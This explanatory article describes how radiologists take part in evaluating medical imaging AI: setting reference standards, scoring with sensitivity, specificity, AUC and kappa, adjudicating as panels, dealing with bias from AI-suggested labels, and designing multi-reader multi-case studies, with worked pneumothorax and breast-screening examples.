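# Radiologist-in-the-loop evaluation of medical AI: how experts check model outputs and what their checks add

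## What does a radiologist do in the evaluation of a medical AI?

Radiologist-in-the-loop evaluation tests medical imaging software with the help of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and ultrasound images. This testing happens both before and after a product reaches hospitals. Most of the software uses machine learning, which means it has learned from large collections of past scans to find disease, measure it or describe it in words.

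The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public list of those that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were for radiology devices. Radiologists have often had little part in testing these devices. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the public summaries of 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024 and found that only 56 (8%) had been through a test that included a human user. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since companies do not always describe their testing fully in these summaries.

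### What the radiologist writes and what the software produces

Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two small observational studies and found that radiologists spent about two-thirds of their working time performing and interpreting examinations. They record their interpretation in a written report, and writing it well is a separate skill from interpreting the images. Brady (2018), a radiologist, divides the job into interpreting images correctly and communicating the interpretation effectively, and fears that radiologists succeed more often at the first than the second.

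The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format for the report. The report starts with the patient's details and the clinical background. The findings section then describes what is on the images in anatomical and radiological terms and compares them with any earlier scans. The impression comes next and gives the conclusion, and a busy referring doctor may read little else. This section should give a specific diagnosis when possible, alternative diagnoses when appropriate, and advice on further tests.

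Suppose a 23-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain on the right side of his chest. His X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, meaning that air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the top of his right lung has come away from the wall by about a centimetre. This appears on the film as a thin, faint line with no lung markings beyond it, and is easy to miss among the ribs. In the report's findings section, the radiologist describes the line, its position and the normal left lung. The impression is "small right pneumothorax", with advice to repeat the X-ray later. The radiologist also reports the result by telephone, because the College lists pneumothorax among the findings that may need urgent communication outside the usual channels.

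Imaging AI can produce several kinds of output from the same film. The simplest is a probability, such as 0.62 that a pneumothorax is present. A hospital can set a cut-off above which the software raises an alert or moves the film up the radiologist's worklist. Other products mark a region with a box or an arrow. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes one such product, which detects and localises pneumothorax, lung nodules and other chest abnormalities. Software can also trace the edge of the air pocket, which is more exact than drawing a box and allows it to calculate the pocket's size. A heatmap colours the film, usually to show which areas look abnormal or most raised the model's score.

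Programs that draft radiology reports have come to market more recently. In June 2026, South Korea's regulator approved M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). In the United States, the FDA has given at least two drafting tools its breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices that does not itself permit their sale. One would cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The other remains investigational, according to the company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

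A vision-language model, which takes images and text and responds in text, can also answer a typed question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and explain its reasoning. Other software produces a new image. For example, the FDA has cleared NextMR, which generates a three-dimensional image of the bones of the lower spine from an ordinary MRI scan in under a minute (Imaging Technology News, *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform*, 2026). Without it, surgeons would often need another scan to see the bone in that detail.

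Radiologists do more than one job in evaluation, partly because some model outputs are harder to score than others. Software can easily score a probability once someone has settled the right answer, but a paragraph of text or a synthetic spine image is much harder.

### One X-ray in four roles

Radiologists can set the reference standard, take the same test as the model, read scans with the model's help, or grade the model's output. They could do all four with the same X-ray, and researchers would learn something different each time.

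The reference standard is the procedure that determines which answer counts as correct for each case. For example, a radiologist might read a chest X-ray without seeing the model's output and record "pneumothorax present, right side". A CT scan from the same afternoon would make this answer more reliable, and many studies use a panel of experts instead of one person. Researchers later score the model against these answers, so any mistake in them carries over into every score. If the radiologist misses the faint line of a pneumothorax and records the X-ray as normal, the researchers will count a model's correct detection as a false alarm.

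Next, a different radiologist reads the film without help from the AI. It has to be someone else because the person who set the reference standard would automatically agree with it. The model processes the same film, and the researchers compare both results with the reference standard. On one film, the radiologist might miss the line while the model detects it. Results from several hundred films show whether the model alone is as accurate as a radiologist alone. The model's accuracy with no reader involved is called its standalone performance. The trial behind M4CXR's approval was roughly of this kind. Kim reports that the company compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in radiologists' own reports with the rate in the program's drafts and found the drafts non-inferior, which means not worse by more than a set margin.

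Hospitals seldom use the software alone. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI, and researchers measure what changes. A radiologist now sees the young man's film with a box over the top of the right lung. The box may help her notice the line, but she may also have seen it already, or mistake it for a fold of skin and dismiss the alert. An accurate model can therefore add little if it finds only what its users find anyway, or if they ignore it when it is right. Such studies usually need several readers and many cases, a design called multi-reader multi-case. They can also measure time. Harrison.ai reports from a pilot study that showing readers its draft cut reporting time by 49%, but that figure doesn't show whether the faster reports were as accurate.

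In grading, a radiologist starts from the model's output. Suppose a model has drafted this report for the young man: "Small left apical pneumothorax. Heart size normal." The radiologist compares the draft with the film and marks the wrong side as a clinically significant error, meaning one that could change the patient's treatment, because a doctor who relied on the draft might treat the healthy lung. A program that counted matching words would find only one wrong word. The radiologist's grade reflects how acceptable the text is and how much its errors matter. It gives no direct evidence of what a radiologist would do with the draft on a night shift, when she might quickly correct the side or sign the report as it stands.

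Readers learn little from "radiologists evaluated the model" unless they know which of these jobs the radiologists did. Good results in one role do not guarantee good results in another. A model may outperform radiologists on a test without improving their reading, and graders may approve of draft reports that save no time.

### Looking right, being right and helping the patient

People who call an AI output "clinically plausible" may mean that it looks right to an expert, that it is correct, or that it would help the patient.

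The draft names the wrong side, but a radiologist who read it without the film would have no reason to object, because the phrasing is idiomatic and the finding is common in young men with chest pain. An output can also look worse than it is. A box that covers half the shoulder as well as the top of the lung looks clumsy, but it does contain the pneumothorax.

An output can also be correct but useless. If the emergency doctor has already seen the pneumothorax and is keeping the patient under observation, an alert ten minutes later does not change the patient's care. An alert on the next day's film adds similarly little, because everyone on the ward already knows about the pneumothorax.

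A synthetic image that looks right can be wrong in ways that are especially hard to see. A generated spine may have smooth, sharp and anatomically plausible vertebrae, but a surgeon planning where to put a screw also needs to know that the bone is where the image shows it. Inspection alone cannot establish that, so somebody has to measure the image against a CT scan or another independent record of the same patient. Explanations have a further property, faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its answer.

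The published evidence is mostly about whether outputs are correct. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 products with European certification and sorted the papers using an efficacy scale that predates modern AI. Level 2 of the scale is standalone accuracy, level 3 is radiologists' performance with and without the software, level 4 is effects on treatment, level 5 is effects on the patient's health and level 6 is economic effects. Of the 421 papers in their update, which ran to March 2023, 57% measured standalone accuracy and about 24% reached level 3 or higher. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed paper. The scale has no separate level for experts' opinions of how an output looks, which seems sensible because those opinions are weak evidence by themselves.

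### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

When researchers compare a reader or a model with the reference standard, they usually report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader or model calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative.

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 20 show a pneumothorax. The model flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 90%. It correctly clears 931 of the other 980 and flags 49, so its specificity is 95%. Only 18 of its 67 alerts are correct, about one in four, even though its sensitivity and specificity both sound high. Knowable Magazine explains that when a disease is uncommon, far more people without it are tested than people with it, so there are many more chances for a false alarm.

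Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off. Suppose a model gives three films with a pneumothorax the scores 0.9, 0.62 and 0.4, and four films without one the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.8, it detects one of the three pneumothoraces and raises no false alarms, so its sensitivity is 33% and its specificity is 100%. With a cut-off of 0.35, it detects all three but raises one false alarm, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 75%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all cut-offs.

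The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes it as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The seven films make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one diseased and one healthy film. The diseased film with a score of 0.9 ranks above all four healthy films, and those with 0.62 and 0.4 each rank above three. The diseased film therefore has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Guessing would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

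The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing models, but the cut-off affects patients. If the young man's film is the one that scored 0.62, the same model, with the same AUC, will flag him at a hospital that sets the cut-off at 0.5 but not at one that sets it at 0.65.

A prostate MRI study shows how the three measures work together. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes an experiment in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 examinations for significant cancer. With AI assistance, the AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916. At a fixed threshold on the readers' scale of suspicion, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Because both rose, the readers had become better at distinguishing examinations with significant cancer from those without. If they had only become more willing to call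 cancer, sensitivity would have risen and specificity would have fallen. With AI assistance, readers still rated about half of the examinations without significant cancer as positive.

### Kappa, and why 95% agreement can be poor

All of these measures need a right answer. Often researchers want to know something more basic, which is whether two radiologists give the same answer as each other. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

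kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) uses a common rule of thumb in which values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate a lack of it.

In a hypothetical example, two radiologists, A and B, read two sets of 100 chest X-rays. Pneumothorax appears in about half the X-rays in one set and is rare in the other.

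| | Pneumothorax common | Pneumothorax rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it present | 48 | 1 |
| Only A calls it present | 2 | 2 |
| Only B calls it present | 3 | 3 |
| Both call it absent | 47 | 94 |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 93.2% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.26 |

A and B agree on 95 films in each set, but kappa falls from excellent to poor because chance agreement is higher in the rare set. In that set, A calls 3 films positive and B calls 4. If they had assigned those calls to films at random, both would have said "absent" on 0.97 × 0.96 = 93.1% of films and "present" on 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.1%. Expected chance agreement is therefore 93.2%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or 0.26.

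Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals. The evaluators' agreement was 84%, but their kappa was 0.04. The problem disappears when the answers are spread over several categories. For *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, two coders sorted 1,482 device listings into five types and agreed on 96.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.94.

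Zec and colleagues regard the low values as misleading and recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88 for the same 57 trials. For the rare set in the table, AC1 is 0.95, which may be too high. At least one of the two radiologists called a pneumothorax on six films, and they agreed on only one of those. Nearly all of their 95% agreement comes from films that both found normal, while a patient like the young man depends on the other six. Kappa reflects this poor agreement on the six films, which AC1 largely hides, but a kappa of 0.26 alone does not show that the two agreed on 94 normal films. It is therefore safest to print the four counts when a disease is rare.

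## Who decides what the right answer is?

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend on knowing which films show a pneumothorax, but often nobody knows for certain. Reporting guidance therefore recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" when labels can be uncertain, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points out.

The FDA's guidance on testing detection software with readers lists several possible sources for the standard: another device, an established test such as a biopsy, later imaging or another kind of later examination, or clinicians who review the case. Many researchers instead use the hospital's original report or labels that software has extracted from it. All of these sources contain errors, and several exist only for some patients.

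### Biopsy, follow-up and a second scan

In a biopsy, a pathologist examines a piece of tissue under a microscope. The result is usually the strongest evidence available, although pathologists also disagree and a needle can miss the tumour. The bigger problem is that doctors only take a biopsy when somebody suspects disease, so the results cover only a selected group of patients.

Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have breast cancer. Radiologists suspect it in 80 of them, who then have biopsies. A model flags 78 of those 80 cancers and 5 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. The model's sensitivity for all 100 cancers is 83%, but researchers who count only the women with biopsies will report 98% (78 of 80), an error the FDA calls verification bias.

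Follow-up fills part of the gap. If a woman still has no sign of cancer two years later, her first scan was probably clear. However, some patients never return, a small pneumothorax can heal before the next X-ray, and a cancer that appears after 18 months may not have been there at the start. Using a later outcome as the standard can also change what a study tests. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth. Two of them labelled X-rays by how treatment had turned out three or nine years later, which tests prediction more than detection. Only one study used tissue, and 33 used an expert's reading of the same images that the model received, so in those 33 the reported accuracy measures agreement with a reader.

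A more detailed scan from the same day leaves little time for the patient's condition to change. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, used CT to check the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients. Against CT, the radiologists' original X-ray reports had a sensitivity of 61% for lung opacity, 43% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 6% for emphysema. These low figures partly reflect the limits of X-rays, which often do not show emphysema at all. The reports' brevity may also have lowered the figures. Their median length was five words, and a radiologist who saw mild emphysema in a breathless patient may not have mentioned it. The sample is also selective, since every patient had symptoms that led a doctor to order a CT.

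Sometimes few cases have results from the better test. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the researchers had results from catheter angiography, the usual gold standard, for only one case. They relied on the consensus of two experts who looked at the same MR images as the readers. The most senior reader agreed with the experts every time, which is reassuring, but all three could have missed the same aneurysm.

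### The original report and the labels extracted from it

Almost every hospital scan already has a report, so reports are the easiest standard to obtain, but they are incomplete. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* explains that radiologists usually record what matters to the immediate clinical question and may leave out borderline findings or those that need no action. If researchers count unmentioned findings as absent, a model that correctly detects an unreported old rib fracture is scored as raising a false alarm. Radiologists who later grade the original reports also reject some of them.

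Extracting labels from radiology reports adds its own mistakes. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used the language model GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The new labels matched the old ones 96.4% of the time, but each report is labeled for 18 abnormalities, so the remaining 3.6% comes to nearly 16,000 labels. Radiologists who reviewed samples of these conflicts sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 general cases and in 91 of 99 cases involving enlarged lymph nodes, which suggests that the old labels had a systematic fault for that finding.

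Even labels extracted perfectly from reports would differ from labels based on the images. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays without the reports, and then label the reports without the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Of 794 positive findings on the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of 618 positive findings in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the images.

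Both sets of labels are defensible. The radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history, and could call a white patch "consolidation" because the patient had a fever. Without the history, "lung opacity" may be the most anyone can justify. Still, the choice of labels could change which model a developer picks as the best. Fytas and colleagues ranked models against both sets of labels. For pleural effusion the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.96. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the correlation among fine-tuned vision-language models was only about 0.21.

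### How much radiologists disagree

When the same two consultants labelled the images, their kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis. When they labelled reports, it was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four main findings. Evidently they understood the categories in the same way, and the difficulty was in reading the images. On a second set of 735 public X-rays, kappa between radiologists was 0.62 for effusion and 0.27 for atelectasis.

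Adding more readers does not resolve disagreement about atelectasis. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examined the labels that five radiologists gave to 500 cases in the test set of CheXpert, another public collection. All five called atelectasis present in 32 cases and absent in 200. They disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the total.

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) distinguish three reasons why readers disagree. One reader may miss something, such as a subtle fracture. Two readers may notice the same faint change but disagree about whether it is abnormal, which is common with fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema). Or they may agree that a patch is abnormal but give it different names. A second opinion helps most with the first kind, because the reader who missed the fracture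 can see it once somebody points it out.

### How a panel reaches an answer

Researchers often use several experts because of these disagreements, but practice varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging software. Of these, 17% were labelled by one grader, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more. The number was not reported for the rest.

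The simplest panel method is a majority vote. Three radiologists read each film alone, and the answer that at least two of them give becomes the standard. Another version needs fewer readings because it starts with two readers and brings in a third only when they disagree. The protocol *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* uses this method for 500 X-rays with possible fractures, and adds a meeting for any serious disagreement that remains. Voting is quick, but it discards information, because a film that split the panel two to one gets the same label as one that all three found obvious. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) criticises this loss.

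In adjudication, the readers discuss their disagreements. Duggan and colleagues did this online, so that nobody had to attend a meeting and no senior reader could dominate the discussion. Three radiologists first labelled each film independently. If they disagreed, they took turns to label it again and leave anonymous comments for the others to read. This continued for up to two rounds, which resolved 88% of disagreements, and a majority vote settled the rest.

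A third method is to ask each expert for a probability and average the answers. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which analyses data from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, counts a finding as present if the mean probability from five expert radiologists is above 0.5. Suppose the five experts' probabilities for a faint pneumothorax are 0.9, 0.45, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.52, so the film counts as positive, although four of the five thought a pneumothorax less likely than not. Averaging gives weight to the one confident expert, who may have seen the pleural line that the others missed or may just be overconfident. With the cut-off, a mean of 0.52 gets the same label as a mean of 0.98. Researchers can preserve the difference by using the mean as the label.

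Duggan and colleagues tested how reproducible some of these methods are. Two panels with no members in common labelled the same 1,100 chest X-rays. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. In the "any reader" column, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three panel members saw it.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, any reader | Two panels, after discussion |
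|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority vote was better than a single reader for every finding. Adding discussion helped considerably with fractures and oedema but hardly at all with pneumothorax or airspace opacity. For fractures, the "any reader" rule did as well as discussion and took much less work. Even the best panels were far from interchangeable. In one case, some members of both panels saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. After discussion, one panel decided it was there and the other decided it wasn't. The study had no CT scans to show which panel was right, and high agreement in the table does not prove that either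 panel was correct.

### One model, three sensitivities

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of method can matter, even when the model's output stays the same. Radiologists A, B and C read a set of chest X-rays for pneumothorax, and at least one of them calls it present on 90 films. After discussing those films, they decide that the 10 only A had called positive show skin folds, and that the 20 only B or only C had called positive show real but subtle pneumothoraces.

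| Who first called it present | Films | Model flags | Positive for A alone | Positive by majority | Positive after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40 | 38 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and one other | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | 10 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A only | 10 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| B only or C only | 20 | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| **Model's sensitivity** | | | **47/60 = 78%** | **53/60 = 88%** | **60/80 = 75%** |

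The model looks best against the majority vote, which counts the pneumothoraces that are easiest to see. Discussion adds 20 subtle ones, and the model misses 13 of them. The seven it flags change from false alarms under the majority vote to correct detections after discussion. Sensitivity could have risen instead if the panel had rejected most of the borderline films, because the model would have had fewer difficult cases to find.

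The standard can also change a study's conclusion about whether AI helps people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to label 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect model. AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the labels in a public repository, a statistically significant gain. A new panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded 23 of the 50 knees as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

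The model had been trained on labels from the same repository, so the students may have earned credit for copying mistakes that the model and the labels shared. Other explanations are possible, since a real gain is harder to detect with only 27 knees, and the panelists agreed poorly before discussion, with a kappa of 0.38 on whether arthritis was present.

### Keeping the judges out of the test

The FDA advises that the clinicians who set the standard should not also be readers in the study. Even one vote out of three gives a reader an advantage. If three panel members answered by tossing coins, each would match the majority three times out of four, because she would be outvoted only when both of the others disagreed with her. Someone outside the panel who tossed a coin would match it half the time. A panel member would therefore score too well without the AI, which would leave less room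 for the AI to improve her score. If the AI then helped her correct a mistake that had shaped the standard, researchers would count the correction as an error.

When a panel's answers are the reference standard, the panel scores perfectly by definition, so no model can appear better than it. Suppose CT would show 100 pneumothoraces in a set of films. The panel finds 80 of them, and the model finds 90, including 78 that the panel found and 12 that it missed. Measured against CT, the model's sensitivity is 90% and the panel's is 80%. Measured against the panel, the model's sensitivity is 98% (78 of 80), the panel's is 100%, and the model's 12 extra detections count as false alarms. A model can still outscore individual radiologists on this standard, because they also disagree with the panel. To show that a model is better than the panel, researchers need outside evidence such as CT, biopsy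 or follow-up.

The model being tested should not help set the reference standard, for the same reason that the readers being tested should not. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The researchers accepted the answer whenever the original report and the AI agreed, and reviewed only the conflicts, while seeing the AI's output. This saves a lot of work, but a scan with a clot that both had missed still counted as negative, which makes both look more sensitive than they are. A commentary on a veterinary study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, objects to a more direct version of the problem, in which the AI's own answer counted as a vote on the correct one. By contrast, the hospitals that supplied data for *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025)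 finalised their labels before anyone ran the models and used no model output to create or revise them.

### The RSNA chest radiograph benchmark

In January 2026 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published a benchmark for AI models that read chest X-rays. It contains 200 studies and uses 12 labels, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion, lung nodule and airspace opacity (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026, *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*).

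Wei and colleagues began with 13,735 X-ray studies and their reports. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from the reports, and a smaller language model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched them to the 12 labels. The team sampled 1,000 studies and recruited 17 specialist chest radiologists from four countries. Three radiologists independently reviewed each study. They saw the images and suggested labels but not the original report, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".

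At least two of the three chose "agree all" for 381 studies. The team kept the 123 of these with a less common finding and added the 77 others with the most labels. It published half of the 200 and held back the rest, which only the RSNA uses to test models. Developers cannot train or tune their models on the hidden half, so a model that does much better on the public half has probably learned those particular cases.

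The selection makes the labels more trustworthy but the cases less typical. It removed films on which specialists could not agree, and such films make up much of ordinary practice. It also removed films where the suggested labels needed correction, even if all three radiologists would have made the same correction. But the emphasis on rare and multiple findings makes the benchmark harder than a random sample. Some findings, such as hiatal hernia, appear in fewer than ten cases, so one extra miss can lower a model's sensitivity by more than ten percentage points.

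Agreement among the radiologists looks high for most findings. Kappa was 0.81 for hiatal hernia and 0.75 for pneumothorax, but only 0.48 for airspace opacity. These figures probably overstate agreement, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote, and all three had started from the same suggestions. In Duggan and colleagues' study, where neither was true, single readers reached an alpha of only 0.37 for pneumothorax. Those readers were also less specialised, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

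### Do AI suggestions bias the labels?

The RSNA's radiologists did not approve everything they were shown. In 619 of the 1,000 studies, most of them withheld full agreement. That figure includes "agree mostly", which was meant for plausible but subtle findings, so it does not mean that 62% of the suggestions were wrong. Suggestions could still have influenced the labels that remained. A radiologist may accept a faint nodule because it is on the list, or fail to look for one that isn't. Wei and colleagues did not have anyone label the same films without suggestions, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

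A study of eye images gives some reason for concern. Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, asked three senior specialists to outline signs of diabetic eye disease by hand. On average, the area that two specialists both marked was only 16% of the area that at least one of them marked. In a second phase, one of the specialists and two junior colleagues corrected outlines that an AI had drawn on 16 of the same images, and the overlap rose to 71%. About 90% of the lesions in the final labels came from the AI, and the annotators adjusted the boundaries of only four of those lesions.

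Because the annotators changed between the two phases, the results are hard to compare exactly, but most of the extra agreement came from keeping the same AI outlines. A model with a similar drawing style would score well against these labels even if its boundaries were no more accurate than a specialist's. However, the annotators removed 13 of the 14 AI outlines of cotton-wool spots, pale patches that the AI often got wrong.

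*Digital Registrar*, a study of pathology reports, found that showing pathologists a language model's suggestions had almost no effect. They extracted facts about cancers from 893 reports with the suggestions, and repeated the work without them for 196 of the reports. Kappa differed by an average of 0.015 between the two conditions. The likely reason for the contrast is that a report usually states the tumour's size, so a pathologist can check a suggestion against the text, but there is no text to check for the edge of a blurred lesion. Chest X-ray labels are probably an intermediate case, with a greater risk of suggestions swaying the reader on a faint opacity than on a large effusion.

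Researchers can measure the bias as *Digital Registrar* did, by having experts label some cases without help. They can also restrict AI assistance to the training data. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* used an AI to draft the tumour outlines for training, but two expert radiologists drew those in the test set from scratch. This is slow, and the test set covers only eight patients.

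## How is a study of reading with and without AI designed?

Once a set of cases has a reference standard, researchers can test whether radiologists read the cases more accurately with AI software than without it. The results can easily be misleading, because a radiologist who reads the same scan twice may remember it, some radiologists benefit from the software more than others, and a few hundred scans may happen to suit the software. A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study addresses these problems through both its design and its statistical analysis.

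In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021), van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested Transpara, a program that marks possible breast cancers and scores how suspicious they are. They used tomosynthesis, in which X-rays from several angles produce a layered picture of the breast. Eighteen US radiologists each read 240 examinations twice, and their mean AUC was 0.833 without the program and 0.863 with it. The software was an early version, but the study illustrates most of the choices a study designer has to make.

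### What to compare

The control is usually ordinary reading without the software. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities, recommends this in most cases. If the product is meant to be a second reader, the FDA also accepts a comparison with two clinicians reading each case. That can be a harder test, because a radiologist using the program may find more cancers than one reading alone but fewer than two radiologists would.

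The researchers then decide how large a difference they want to detect. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend starting with the smallest difference that would matter clinically and calculating how many readers and cases are needed to detect it. If the researchers can't afford that many, they have to settle for detecting only a larger difference or accept a greater risk of missing a real one. Some studies only need to show non-inferiority, meaning that reading with AI is not worse than reading without it by more than a set margin, for example when the AI is mainly meant to save time.

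Van Winkel and colleagues planned to test first whether the AUC was higher with the program. They would test reading time, sensitivity, specificity, and the program's standalone AUC, in that order, only if the first test succeeded. This fixed order limits false positives. Five independent tests of a useless program, each at the 5% level, would have a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

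The study also tests how the software displays its findings. Half of the 18 radiologists had an additional flat image of the breast and could click on a mark to jump to the layer with the suspected cancer. Their average reading time fell by 19% with the software, compared with 4% for the others, who had to scroll through the layers to find the marks.

### Choosing the cases

Cancer is so rare in screening that a random sample would be impractical. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, researchers would need about 13,000 examinations to include 65 women with cancer, and 18 radiologists reading each one twice would produce 468,000 readings. At the speeds in the tomosynthesis study by van Winkel and colleagues, that would take about 5,000 hours. Their study took about 92 hours of reading because they enriched the set with disease, selecting 65 women with cancer, 65 with benign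 findings and 110 with neither from a pool of 360.

They also chose cancers that were harder to detect than usual. Three radiologists who did not take part in the reading rated how subtle each cancer was, with the third settling disagreements. They planned to include every subtle cancer, as many moderately subtle ones as possible, and at least five obvious ones. The FDA calls a study with unusually difficult cases a stress test, and encourages the approach because it can show a difference with fewer cases. Researchers learn almost nothing about whether the software helps from a cancer that every radiologist finds without it.

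Some results from an enriched study don't apply outside it. In the earlier example, about one in four of the pneumothorax model's alerts were correct when 2% of patients had the condition. If half of them had it, 95% of alerts would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity vary with how difficult the cases are, though not directly with prevalence. Readers may also behave differently when they expect a lot of disease.

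*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how case difficulty can affect the measured benefit of AI. The researchers ran two studies of Google software that looks for lung cancer on CT, one with six radiologists in the United States and one with six in Japan. They favoured difficult cases: cancers that had initially seemed less worrying and harmless nodules that had seemed more worrying. In the US study, AI raised specificity from 57% to 63%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points before rounding. The researchers then took the cases that came from a large national screening trial and reweighted them to resemble all of the trial's patients. Specificity without AI was now 83%, and AI raised it by 3.4 points, so a hospital relying on the original figure would have expected too large a gain.

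The FDA advises against choosing study cases based on how the software performed on them. Otherwise, a company could fill the study with cancers that its product finds and radiologists miss. The cases also have to be independent of those used to develop the software.

### Choosing the readers and dividing the work

Readers should resemble the people who will use the product. If they all come from one clinic, they may have similar training and habits, and the result may not apply elsewhere. In the tomosynthesis study, half of the radiologists spent more than 75% of their professional time on breast imaging and half spent less. All practised with the program on 50 examinations outside the test set, so that they would not be learning to use it during the study.

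Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about radiologists in general. With fewer, they would limit the conclusion to the readers who took part.

Most MRMC studies are fully crossed, meaning every reader reads every case in both conditions, so radiologists and cases serve as their own controls. This design makes the best use of a given number of cases, but it's demanding for the readers. Van Winkel and colleagues needed 480 readings from each radiologist.

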